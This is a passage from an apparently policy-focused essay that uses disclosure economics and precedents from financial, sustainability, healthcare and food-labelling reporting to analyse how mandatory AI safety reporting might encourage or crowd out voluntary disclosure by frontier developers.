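If the cost of publishing is c = 0.1 and the range has width w = 1, 20 per cent stay silent. Once the cost reaches half the width, nobody publishes.

Now suppose the law requires a headline rating that shows whether a developer is in the upper or lower half. This leaves readers uncertain over a range only 0.5 wide. The disclosure cost is still 0.1, so the share of developers that stay silent in each half is 2 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 40 per cent.

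The newly silent developers all score above 0.5. Without the rating, readers would assume that a silent developer scored about 0.1, the average of the silent group between 0 and 0.2. A developer with a score of 0.6 would gain 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by publishing, so it publishes. With the rating, readers already know that it scored above 0.5. The silent developers in that half have scores from 0.5 to 0.7, so readers put it at 0.6 even if it stays silent, and it gains nothing by publishing. The requirement crowds out further disclosure because it reveals enough of the good news that publishing the rest is not worth the cost.

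The rating leaves readers knowing less. Without it, they learn every score above 0.2 exactly and can tell that a silent developer is in the bottom fifth. The rating adds nothing to this, and they lose the exact scores between 0.5 and 0.7. A slightly more detailed rating with five equal bands is worse, because nobody publishes and readers know each score only to within 0.2. The rating would need at least 12 bands before readers' average squared error fell below its level with no rating.

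*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) gives a related result in a more general setting. When disclosing verifiable information is costly, better outside information can discourage disclosure so much that the reader is worse off. The paper also finds that, under some conditions, better information from one source encourages others to reveal more when concealing information is costly.

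A penalty for knowingly withholding results therefore helps to offset crowding out. If the penalty is k, silence is worth k less to a developer, and the silent share falls to 2(c − k) / w. With the two-band rating and k = 0.05, the share is 20 per cent, the same as with neither the rating nor the penalty. A penalty equal to the cost of disclosure, c, would bring the share to zero. The penalty works only if someone discovers the concealment.

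Crowding out also depends on how much the headline reveals about the optional result. The calculation assumes that both concern the same quality. If the headline covers cyber safeguards and the optional result concerns deception, the headline may tell readers almost nothing about deception. In that case, the range stays at 1 and the silent share at 20 per cent. This favours choosing required measures that give little information about one another, although regulators would still need some overlap to cross-check them.

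A more precise test can also encourage disclosure. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a second result from Verrecchia (1990), that more precise information lowers the cut-off for disclosure because withholding it hurts the firm more. A common test protocol could therefore lead more developers to publish even if it did not reduce the cost of publishing.

### When readers don't know whether data exist

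Managers also withhold information that would cost them nothing to reveal. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) set out to explain this, using earnings forecasts as an example. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager without any can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

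Suppose a developer has no data with probability q, and scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A silent developer either has no data, in which case its expected score is 0.5, or has a score below the cut-off T. Readers value silence at the average of these possibilities, weighted by how common each is. A developer at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent:

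T = [q/2 + (1 − q)T²/2] / [q + (1 − q)T]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − q)T² + 2qT − q = 0. The positive solution is:

T = √q / (1 + √q)

If half of developers have no data, those with data withhold results below 0.41. If only a tenth have none, the cut-off falls to 0.24. A law that requires developers to run a test and lets readers know that they ran it lowers the share with no data, so more developers publish their results.

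| Developers with no data | Cut-off for those with data | All developers: have data but withhold it | All developers: publish |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Reducing q from 50 to 10 per cent more than doubles the share of developers that publish. The share that hide bad results stays at about a fifth, because many developers that previously had no data now have bad results to hide. That share falls once almost all developers have data, because there is then hardly any innocent explanation for not publishing. A testing duty with generous exemptions would get a lot of information published but leave many of the worst results hidden.

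Inconclusive tests also give sellers an excuse for staying silent about bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality, and buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. A developer could comply fully with a duty to test and still benefit from this ambiguity, unless it also had to report inconclusive results.

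In Dye's model, a headline that narrows the range of possible scores doesn't reduce voluntary disclosure. Smith shows that when scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on their spread. The same is true of uniformly distributed scores, because the disclosure cut-off is always the same fraction of the way up the range. The effect of a headline therefore depends on why developers had been silent.

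Most developers probably have both reasons. When the same calculation includes both, with a disclosure cost of 0.1, the following shares of all developers publish the optional result.

| | No headline | Headline reveals which half |
|---|---:|---:|
| No duty to test (50% lack data) | 24% | 19% |
| Duty to test (10% lack data) | 58% | 46% |

Requiring the headline alone reduces optional publication. Requiring both the headline and testing nearly doubles it, but requiring testing without the headline increases it even more. The percentages depend on the assumed cost and on evenly spread scores, so they aren't forecasts. But they show that a required core can increase optional reporting overall even though its headline discourages some.

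### Required reports that make voluntary ones believable

Besides changing what readers expect, a required report can change whether they believe what a developer volunteers, or how they interpret it. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) examined how changes in reporting requirements affect what firms choose to disclose.

Gigler and Hemmer (1998), in *On the Frequency, Quality, and Informational Role of Mandatory Financial Reports*, emphasize that required reports can confirm earlier voluntary disclosures. A manager may announce good results long before the audited accounts come out. Investors have more reason to believe the announcement if the accounts will later expose a false one. A required AI measure could do the same for voluntary statements on the same subject. If a developer voluntarily breaks its incidents down by type, readers can check that the counts add up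 to an audited total. The total would not help them check a voluntary claim about how well the developer's staff investigated those incidents.

Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, showed that what a firm volunteers depends on its required report as well as on its private information. Readers use the required report to form expectations, then judge what the firm volunteers or withholds against them. For example, a mediocre optional result may be worth publishing if the required result is bad, but not if it is excellent.

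*Financial Reporting and Supplemental Voluntary Disclosures* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2007) studies private information that helps readers interpret a required figure. Suppose a developer reports that 2 per cent of attacks got past its safeguards, and it also knows how skilled the attackers were. If they were experts, this detail makes the figure more impressive and the developer will want to publish it, but if they were novices, it makes the figure look worse and the developer has a reason to leave it out. Requiring developers to report the test conditions along with the result would remove this choice and make the required core less misleading.

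### Moving effort to what readers measure

All these models take the developer's safety work as given and predict what the developer will report. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines how rewards affect the work itself. In its model, an employee has several tasks, but the employer can measure performance well on only some of them.

Suppose a safety team on a fixed salary is willing to work 100 hours a week and doesn't mind how it divides them. Its managers ask it to spend 50 hours lowering a published safeguard failure rate and 50 looking for unidentified dangers. Then the company introduces a bonus for lowering the failure rate. Only work on the failure rate now earns extra pay, so the team spends all its time on that. Even a small bonus has this effect, and the company may do better without one.

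A headline indicator could affect a developer in a similar way, with reputation or sales in place of the bonus. The developer would spend less time producing optional results and so have fewer to report, even if it didn't cheat or hide anything. Researchers have looked for this pattern in schools and hospitals.

The example is extreme because the team doesn't care which task it does and the two tasks compete for the same hours. Real researchers often care about finding unknown dangers. Attacks that test a published safeguard may also reveal unexpected weaknesses, so work on one task can help with the other. A company could also respond to a headline by hiring more safety staff, whereas in the example it can only reassign existing staff. The problem is most serious if the safety budget is fixed and developers can improve what the headline measures without learning much else.

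Companies can also split the tasks between different people. A regulator could have independent evaluators look for new dangers and pay them regardless of what they find, so that the developer's interest in its headline figure wouldn't affect how hard the evaluators search.

### Do readers distrust silence?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in the laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then responded. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders concealed, so withholding was a sensible response to receivers' lack of scepticism.

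A modest share of overly trusting readers is enough to prevent full disclosure. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, disclosure is free and every developer has data. A share s of readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 0.5, while the rest correctly work out the average score of the silent group. Developers then stay silent if they score below a cut-off T, where T = s/2 + (1 − s)T/2, which gives T = s / (1 + s). The worst 20 per cent of developers stay silent if a quarter of readers are too trusting, and the worst third do if half of readers are.

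Receivers in the laboratory lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports rarely get any, because they don't normally find out what a silent developer was withholding. The Hugging Face breach was an exception. A large customer or a specialist regulator will probably be warier than a laboratory volunteer, but their wariness may not lead a developer to disclose more if it cares most about public opinion.

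A VoxEU column about these experiments concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". In a two-tier system, publishing a list of which developers had left each optional measure blank would help. The list would be more useful if it also distinguished tests that a developer hadn't run from results that it had chosen not to publish.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

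Truthful reporting is a reasonable assumption for simple facts, such as how much computing power a company used for a task, especially where a regulator can examine the records. The assumption is much weaker for dangerous-capability tests, because a truthfully reported low score may only mean that the developer put little effort into the test. Grossman suggested warranties for cases where buyers can't verify quality but can observe a breakdown. Warranties would be hard to apply to catastrophic risk, since no developer could credibly promise to compensate everyone harmed by a mass-casualty attack.

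Readers also don't always agree on which results are good. If customers and regulators want different scores on a hacking test, they will draw opposite conclusions when a developer doesn't publish its score. Unravelling works better for safeguard failure rates, because almost everyone prefers a lower rate on the same test.

Smith explains that firms tend to disclose good news unless it would also encourage competitors. An impressive capability result may show rivals that an approach is worth copying. Evidence that a company's safeguards work helps rivals less, so the theory predicts more voluntary reporting about safeguards than about capabilities. But a detailed report on a safeguard may show attackers how to get around it, which complicates the prediction.

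Outsiders also often can't tell whether a developer has a particular result. Smith recommends Dye's model for such cases and gives the example of clinical trials, where outsiders don't know when verifiable results will arrive. He prefers the cost explanation where a firm plainly has the information, as when it redacts a contract. AI developers fit both descriptions, since a redacted passage in a safety framework shows that the information exists, while a company whose system card doesn't mention a test may never have run it.

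Dye's model treats the chance of having no data as fixed, but developers can choose not to test. Arnold and Llerena warn about companies skipping assessments. If publishing a bad result would hurt a developer and readers accept silence, the developer has a reason not to run the test. The law therefore has to require the test as well as the disclosure of any results.

Companies may volunteer more than the models predict. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news and cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often they did. The basic models assume that managers care only about the immediate share price, but managers may also want a reputation for openness or fear that investors will sue if they hide bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their containment failures, and both have reasons to care what regulators will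 think of them in a few years.

Unravelling can occur with only a few frontier developers, since Grossman's argument works with one seller. But percentages are a poor guide to what so few companies will do. With five developers, a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share withholding results is just one more company staying silent. If that company has the most capable model, readers lose far more than a fifth of the information they need.

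## Did required reporting elsewhere lead to more voluntary reporting?

Companies outside AI have combined required and voluntary reporting for decades, and studies of how voluntary reporting responds to rule changes have found mixed results. In American financial reporting, companies with better-audited accounts volunteer more forecasts, but when companies were required to report more of their news, the required reports seem to have replaced some forecasts. National mandates for sustainability reporting increased the total amount that companies disclose, but their effect on voluntary disclosure is less clear.

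This question is hard to answer partly because a company's total disclosure can rise while its voluntary reporting falls. Suppose a company publishes four figures voluntarily, and a new law requires three, one of which the company already publishes. If it only adds the two missing figures, its total rises from four to six, but only three of those are voluntary. If it also drops one of the voluntary figures, its total is five, which is still more than before the law, even though the requirement crowded out voluntary reporting. A study that counts all disclosures would record an increase in both cases.

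### Audited accounts and managers' forecasts

Companies listed in the United States must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. Their managers can also choose to forecast earnings. If Gigler and Hemmer are right that required reports can confirm voluntary ones, more reliable accounts should make these forecasts more believable.

Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, tested whether audits and voluntary forecasts support each other. They used audit fees to measure how thoroughly companies had their accounts checked. Companies that committed to higher fees issued more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts, and investors found those forecasts more informative. In a 2010 summary, Ball and colleagues said further tests suggested that litigation risk was not driving the results.

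The companies compared chose their own levels of auditing, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A manager who plans to forecast often may buy a more thorough audit so that investors will believe the forecasts. In that case, forcing a reluctant company to pay for a better audit might not make it forecast more.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal, provided a better test because its clients had to find new auditors. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues found in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* that these companies disclosed more after the change and issued forecasts more often. Because the companies hadn't chosen when to switch, it is less likely that they changed auditors as part of a plan to forecast more. But former Andersen clients also had an unusual reason to reassure investors, since their old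 auditor had just lost its reputation. Congress also tightened financial reporting law in 2002.

Both studies concern how well required company reports are checked. They support auditing a required core of AI safety metrics, but they are weaker evidence that requiring these metrics without auditing them would encourage voluntary reporting.

Ball and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other kinds of disclosure, especially non-financial ones, because earnings forecasts can be checked unusually directly against actual earnings. Some statements by AI developers can be checked in a similar way. For example, a developer might predict that experts will review half of the changes to its training code next quarter, and an auditor could compare that prediction with the share actually reviewed.

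A claim about catastrophic risk is much harder to confirm. Suppose a developer says its model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is 1 per cent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent (0.99^10), compared with 99 per cent if the developer's claim were true. Ten such years would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the developer had understated the risk tenfold.

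### Event filings that replaced forecasts

Listed American companies must also file a report, Form 8-K, when certain events occur. In March 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission added new kinds of events and required prompt disclosure of some information that had previously appeared only in quarterly reports. Companies had four business days to make most filings, according to Mondaq's *Revised Form 8-K New Disclosure Items and Shorter Filing Deadlines*.

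Noh, So and Weber (2019), in *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures*, compared these filings with companies' voluntary guidance, such as earnings forecasts. Companies gave less guidance when they made more of these filings, and this relationship became stronger after the 2004 expansion. Noh, So and Weber conclude that companies used the required filings as substitutes for guidance.

Noh and colleagues also found that increases in filings tended to coincide with falling profits, but less so after 2004. They infer that companies had begun to use the form for general news rather than mainly bad news. Managers may have had less reason to issue guidance once investors were getting this information from the filings.

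The main weakness is that the new rules applied to listed companies generally, so there was no similar group of exempt listed companies to compare with. Other reforms were also taking effect at about the same time. A company that is merging with a rival or replacing its executives will file many event reports and may find its earnings unusually hard to forecast. That difficulty would reduce guidance even if managers didn't regard the filings as a substitute.

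The audit studies and the 8-K study are compatible. An audit makes a manager's forecast more believable without giving investors the forecast, while an 8-K filing gives them news that the manager might otherwise have volunteered. A required AI safety metric could increase voluntary reporting if it helps readers check what developers volunteer, or reduce it if it makes that information redundant.

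Substitution did not necessarily leave investors worse informed, because 8-K filings are public. It is much more damaging when the required reports are confidential, as California's incident reports are. If OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face breach to the state and had then decided not to publish its own account, state officials would have received a short statement, but the public would not have seen the detailed account that OpenAI published.

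Companies may volunteer a figure even when they must already report one on the same subject. *A Tale of Two Forecasts*, by Chen, Chi and Shevlin, examines forecasts of companies' effective tax rates, meaning tax as a share of profit. American accounting rules require companies to estimate the rate for the whole year when they prepare quarterly accounts. Some managers also volunteer a forecast of it in calls with investors. They are more likely to do so when the company's taxes are complicated, and their forecasts add information to the required ones. The study is evidence that required and voluntary forecasts can coexist, but it doesn't show whether the requirement led to more voluntary forecasts, because it doesn't show what managers would have volunteered without it.

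*Guiding Through the Fog* (2015) sets out the explanation that managers provide extra information to help investors understand complicated accounts, along with a more cynical view of why accounts are complex. Managers who benefit from confusion have little reason to clear it up, so complexity could also discourage voluntary disclosure.

### National sustainability mandates

Ioannou and Serafeim (2019), in *The Consequences of Mandatory Corporate Sustainability Reporting*, examined rules in China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa that required companies to disclose environmental, social and governance information. They matched companies covered by the rules with similar companies that were not, then compared how each group's disclosure changed. For example, if the average disclosure score rose by 15 points among covered companies and by 7 among the matched companies, the estimated effect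 of the rules would be 8 points.

The Economics Observatory, which summarises research for a general audience, reports that disclosures increased in volume and quality in countries with these mandates. The increase in volume could just be compliance. Ioannou and Serafeim provide better evidence that mandates encouraged voluntary reporting. They found that companies also obtained outside assurance and adopted reporting guidelines to make their disclosures more credible and comparable, even where regulation required neither.

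Ioannou and Serafeim also found that increases in disclosure driven by the rules were associated with higher company valuations, as measured by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. If investors reward fuller reporting, companies have a commercial reason to disclose more than the law requires.

Matching can't remove every difference between countries. Governments tend to pass reporting laws when investors and the public are already becoming interested in the subject, and that interest could lead companies to report more even without a law. A similar company in another country might not face the same pressure, so the comparison could overstate the law's effect.

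The wider literature doesn't settle whether required reporting increases voluntary reporting. Christensen, Hail and Leuz reviewed research in accounting, finance, management and economics to predict what would happen if the United States adopted mandatory sustainability standards, but they didn't measure the effects of an actual mandate. The Economics Observatory describes the research as patchy and says it is hard to link particular features of reporting to particular outcomes. The four-country study compares having a mandate with not having one, whereas AI regulators also have to decide how much disclosure to require.

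The European Union is a recent example of mandatory reporting replacing voluntary reporting. *The State of Sustainability Reporting* (Huchet-Bodet and Pérez Ludeña, 2025) examined reports from 14,682 listed companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million. It attributes a fall in Europeans' use of the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, which are voluntary in most countries, to new mandatory EU standards. The EU has since begun to cut back those mandatory standards. In the sample, 55 per cent of EU companies used the mandatory standards, and 68 per cent used at least one of the two sets.

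Some European companies moved much of the information they had reported under the voluntary standards into a required report, so a fall in the number using those standards doesn't necessarily mean that European companies became less open. The data can't show whether any information was lost in the move, because they cover only references to each set of standards, not how completely companies answered them.

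### Optional reporting of supply-chain emissions

Some countries require companies to report some of their greenhouse-gas emissions and leave the rest optional. Since 2013, Britain has required listed companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Reporting is largely optional for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, including those from suppliers and from customers using the products. For many companies, these emissions are much larger than the ones they must report.

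An imaginary carmaker is responsible for 100 units of emissions. Its factories and electricity account for 3, its suppliers for 20, customers driving its cars for 75, and business travel and other small sources for 2. The required figure covers only factories and electricity, or 3 per cent of the total. If the company volunteers only the 2 units from business travel and other small sources, it can truthfully say that it reports supply-chain emissions, but it has disclosed about 2 per cent of them (2 out of 97).

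The number of companies that report "some" supply-chain emissions shows little about how complete their reports are. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used accounting standard, divides these emissions into 15 categories, and a company can report only those that are easiest to measure or least embarrassing. Huchet-Bodet and Pérez Ludeña found that 62 per cent of reports using the Global Reporting Initiative's standards referred to its emissions standard, more than for any other topic. But that standard has separate disclosures for a company's own emissions and its supply-chain emissions, so a report that refers to it could cover only the company's own.

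Investors ask for more than governments require. CDP, a non-profit organisation, collects environmental data from companies on investors' behalf. Companies that mentioned CDP in their reports made up 21 per cent of the same sample by number and 51 per cent by market value. Investors seem to ask the largest companies for detail first. Large companies may also find it easier to cover the cost of answering.

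Some gaps in supply-chain reporting are innocent, because a manufacturer may not know how much gas its suppliers burn. AI developers can similarly argue that they don't know what happens after other companies build products on their models. This is more convincing from a developer that releases its model weights, which lets anyone run the model privately, than from one that runs every query on its own computers and can study the records.

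The emissions rules belong with the cases that show no clear effect. The size of the optional part and the number of companies reporting it don't show whether the required core encouraged or discouraged optional reporting. Finding that out would take a comparison with similar companies that faced no requirement.

### The Global Reporting Initiative's two options

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes the world's most widely used sustainability standards, is the closest precedent for a two-tier AI rule. Huchet-Bodet and Pérez Ludeña, who work for GRI, found that 40 per cent of the large listed companies in their sample referred to the standards.

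GRI originally graded reports A, B or C according to how much they disclosed. Cohen (2020), in *GRI Standards shape up or shape out*, recalls that companies graded A boasted about it in press releases, and calls the system misleading. In 2013 GRI replaced the grades with two tiers, Core and Comprehensive, for companies that wanted to say their reports were "in accordance" with its guidelines.

Core provided the minimum information needed to understand an organisation, its main impacts and how it managed them, according to AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' association. Comprehensive added disclosures on strategy, ethics and governance, and more detail on impacts. In its *Exposure draft of Universal Standards* (2020), GRI proposed replacing both with a single set of requirements. It revised the proposal after consultation and adopted the final version in 2021.

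| | Core | Comprehensive | Single option from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures on each important topic | At least one | All | All that are relevant to the company's impacts |
| General disclosures about the company | A limited set | A fuller set | The full set, with reasons for any permitted omissions |

People who commented on GRI's proposal said that many organisations used the Core option, while the Comprehensive option was "not widely used" and had not become a way for companies to stand out (GRI, 2021). GRI gave no figures for either option in its summary of the comments.

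However, Bastian Buck, GRI's chief of standards at the time, told Cohen that many companies published a Core report but went far beyond its requirements. He said that by declaring Core, they "were not setting an accurate expectation for their report". Buck had a proposal to defend and didn't say how many companies he meant, but he is unlikely to have misjudged the general pattern.

Companies got no credit on their label for partial progress. If a company needed 50 more disclosures to qualify for Comprehensive and published 45, it got the same Core label as a company that published none. If the last five were the most expensive or embarrassing, it made sense for the company to publish what it found useful and settle for Core.

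A public list of the optional measures each AI developer left blank would avoid this problem, but a single badge for "enhanced disclosure" would recreate the Comprehensive option.

Core also let companies choose which disclosure to report on each topic, and Cohen notes that they could pick the easiest. Two companies that both listed emissions as an important topic could therefore comply without publishing any figure in common. An AI rule could avoid this fault by requiring every developer to report the same few safety measures. That would make their reports easier to compare, although the comparison would also draw more attention to those few figures.

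#### Why GRI dropped the distinction

GRI's main argument for the change was clarity. Buck said GRI had used tiers because it wanted to bring everyone along, but eventually needed a clear threshold like those in financial reporting, where a company either complies or doesn't. Supporters also wanted to remove the impression that companies using Comprehensive were better than those using Core, since a company can disclose a lot without treating its workers well.

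GRI received 144 submissions on the draft. It reports that 10 to 30 per cent of respondents supported a single option and 10 to 30 per cent had concerns about it. The critics wanted GRI to find out why companies stayed with the Core option before abolishing it. They also argued that having two options let companies improve their reporting over time, and that smaller companies would struggle to meet the new requirements. An Argentine consultancy warned in GRI's *Public comments to revisions on the reporting model in the Universal Standards* that GRI risked losing reporting companies if it didn't let them explain missing governance information.

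GRI conceded this point. The draft would have allowed no omissions from the general disclosures or from those on how companies identify and manage their important topics, but the final version allows companies to omit most of these items if they give an accepted reason, such as confidentiality or missing data. Seven items remain compulsory, including the entities that the report covers, the reporting period, any corrections to earlier figures, the company's approach to outside assurance, and how it decided which topics were important.

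All seven describe how the company made the report, not how the company performed, which helps readers judge everything else in it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to state which models and tests its report covers, how it chose them, which earlier results it has revised and who checked the figures. A developer could rarely claim that this information was too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and publishing it would make selective reporting easier to spot.

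#### A remaining way out

GRI still offers a lower tier for companies that can't meet all the requirements. They can report "with reference to" the standards, using only selected parts. Fewer than 10 per cent of respondents objected that companies could use this option to report favourable issues and leave out their failures. GRI kept it, partly for companies that need only certain disclosures to comply with a particular regulation, and recommended that the others move to full reporting over time.

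The new system took effect in January 2023, according to GRI's FAQ. By the end of 2025, 23 per cent of the large listed companies in GRI's sample used its standards formally and another 17 per cent informally. The formal group combines full and partial users, so the figures don't show whether former Core reporters moved up to full reporting or down to the partial option. The changes in EU law would also make it hard to compare reporting before and after the switch.

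The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) and GRI (2024) found that companies that followed GRI's standards strictly tended to score higher on social performance than companies that followed them partly. GRI has an interest in that result, and WBA bases its assessments partly on what companies publish. Well-run companies may also simply be better at reporting. WBA and GRI acknowledge that using a standard doesn't guarantee a high score, because the reporting may be incomplete.

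GRI's experience is useful evidence about how companies and readers respond to labels, but weaker evidence about legal requirements, because most companies could legally choose Core, Comprehensive or neither.

### What separates the cases

Financial reporting and GRI reporting differ most clearly in verification. Auditors check the required financial accounts, which can later show that a forecast was false. GRI recommends outside assurance but doesn't require it. When nobody checks the core disclosures, honest companies gain less by adding to them, because readers have no more reason to believe those companies than any others.

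Investor demand also affects voluntary reporting. Shareholders in a listed company can react to a forecast within minutes, and analysts will ask managers why they have stopped giving one. Some frontier developers are private, and their main investors can ask for confidential briefings, so investor demand may produce more information without making any of it public. Google and Meta are listed, but most shareholders care much less about a single safety test than about advertising revenue.

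Large business customers and governments might take the investors' place, but they too can negotiate private access to test results when they sign a contract. A government buying AI services could instead require developers to publish the optional measures, which would create demand for public disclosure, as financial markets do for earnings forecasts.

The legal risk of volunteering information also differs. American securities law gives managers some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they include suitable warnings. Liability was a concern in GRI's consultation on its proposal that each company's board or most senior executive acknowledge responsibility for applying the standards. Some respondents warned that this would push companies towards the partial option, and that asking boards to vouch for the quality and truth of the information would expose them to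 legal liability. GRI removed the acknowledgement from the final version.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption should make honest developers less afraid of publishing uncertain findings. After an accident, however, prosecutors and private claimants could still use a developer's detailed public account as evidence in cases under other laws. Lawyers would therefore often have good reason to advise developers to say less in their optional disclosures.

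The field studies also all describe average behaviour among many companies, but frontier AI has only about five leading developers, and each can watch what the others publish. If two start reporting a measure, a third may feel exposed and follow. They could just as easily settle on publishing very little, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum did cluster in the middle of the 2025 transparency rankings.

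The small number of frontier developers also makes the effect of a new rule hard to measure. California's revenue threshold separates large developers from smaller ones, but OpenAI and a start-up differ in too many other ways for a good comparison. A regulator could at least record which optional measures each developer publishes before the rule begins and track the same measures afterwards. It could then see whether a developer had added to its voluntary reporting or only relabelled what it already published as compliance.

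## Do headline figures hide gaps?

Published scores have sometimes hidden a decline in quality. After the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes, they improved on the published measures and got worse on others. When two states published the results of heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons became more selective about their patients, and the sickest patients fared worse. But simple published measures can also do a lot of good: warning labels in Chile led manufacturers to make healthier food, and English hospital waiting times fell under public targets. There are no comparable studies of frontier AI, although several AI figures from 2026 show how much a single score can depend on the tester's method.

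### Neglect of unpublished measures

In 2002 the US government launched the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which published scores so that families could compare homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes' scores then improved on the reported dimensions of care and deteriorated on the unreported ones. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores, which gave homes a commercial reason to raise them.

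Cost-cutting could have worsened the aspects of care that weren't published, but Lu found no evidence that homes had reduced the inputs that affect quality. The pattern fits Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model better. For example, if the government publishes the rate of bedsores but not how many residents can still walk, nurses might spend more time preventing bedsores and less time helping residents walk. The home would look better to a family comparing scores, even if most residents were less mobile than before.

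The nursing home scores may have had little effect on quality or demand on average, though homes facing more competition improved more than others. Frontier developers compete hard for customers, so a headline indicator that those customers cared about would probably affect developers more than the scores affected a nursing home with no rivals nearby.

Lu could detect the decline only because data existed on the unpublished measures. If developers stop running an optional test once the required tier takes effect, there will be no such data, and outsiders won't be able to find out later whether performance on that test got worse.

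### Figures close to a cut-off

From 2001 to 2005, each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, a public body that runs hospitals or ambulance services, received an annual public rating of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood call this system "naming and shaming" in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they argue that governing by targets assumes that the part of performance the government measures can represent the whole, and that errors and gaming in the measurements don't matter.

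Ambulance services, for instance, had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and at some services the recorded times clustered suspiciously just below eight minutes. Changing a record from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 50 seconds makes a late response count as on time without helping the patient. A crew that has already missed the target also gets no credit for arriving after 9 minutes instead of 20.

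Targets also brought real gains. The LSE, where Bevan works, quotes the health commentator Nicholas Timmins, who has no doubt that the regime worked and writes that waiting times in England "duly fell, sharply and steadily". Some gaming is therefore not enough reason to reject a headline measure. If a hospital reports cutting its average wait from 12 months to 6, and the true figure is 7, its patients are still much better off. But nobody can tell from the hospital's own figures alone whether the true average is 7 months or 11.

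#### Warning labels in Chile

Chile requires warning labels on food whose sugar or calorie concentration exceeds set thresholds. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that shoppers switched from labelled products to unlabelled ones, mostly where they had wrongly believed the labelled product was healthy. Manufacturers changed many recipes, and many products ended up close to the thresholds.

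With a warning-label threshold of 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams, a manufacturer could remove the label from a cereal by cutting its sugar 6 per cent, from 10.5 grams to 9.9. A rival that cut its sugar 40 per cent, from 25 grams to 15, would still have to print the label. This gives manufacturers more incentive to make small cuts that cross the threshold than large cuts that don't. The label also doesn't show whether a cereal below the threshold has 9.9 grams or 2.

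Even so, the policy seems to have helped. Barahona and colleagues estimate that the labels raised consumer welfare by an amount equal to 1.8 per cent of total spending, and that the manufacturers' responses increased the benefit. A follow-up paper, *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), found that consumers reduced their sugar intake by 9 per cent and their calorie intake by 6 per cent, mainly by choosing different products of the same type, such as another cereal. They responded more where the label gave them new information. The clustering at the thresholds varied a lot between types of food, as one would expect if some recipes are more expensive to change than others.

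When a manufacturer cuts sugar to avoid a label, the food really does contain less sugar, and a laboratory can confirm this by testing a box from any shop. AI capability thresholds are easier to game, in the sense of improving the figure without improving what it measures. Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 50 on a hacking test. A developer whose model scores 51 could make the model less capable, or it could run the test again with less effort and report 49. An outsider who saw only the 49 couldn't tell which it had done.

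#### Reporting thresholds for toxic chemicals

Reporting thresholds can distort a public record even if nobody manipulates the data. American right-to-know rules require companies to disclose how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, but exempt those that manufacture, process or use less than a threshold amount. Academics, regulators and campaigners use the data to judge environmental performance. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) uses data from Massachusetts to examine how these thresholds affect the conclusions people can validly draw.

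Suppose the reporting threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds of use a year. A factory uses 10,500 pounds one year and reports releasing 1,000. The next year it releases 950 pounds but files no report, because it used only 9,500. Its releases have fallen by 50 pounds, but the total in public reports falls by 1,000.

The same thing could happen with AI incident counts. California officials didn't count the Hugging Face breach because it didn't meet SB 53's threshold. If a developer had one reportable incident this year and five events just below the threshold next year, the official count would fall from one to zero. Readers would need to know how many events the threshold excluded before treating the fall as an improvement.

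### Choosing which cases to count

In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on cardiac surgery outcomes. The states adjusted the results for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more than the formula accounts for.

For example, an average surgeon who operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2 per cent risk of dying, and 10 very ill patients, each with a 20 per cent risk, should expect 3.8 deaths. If the formula accounts for only part of the extra illness and puts the risk for those 10 patients at 10 per cent, it predicts 2.8 deaths. The surgeon then looks about a third worse than expected, and can get a normal score by turning the 10 patients away, without becoming any better at surgery.

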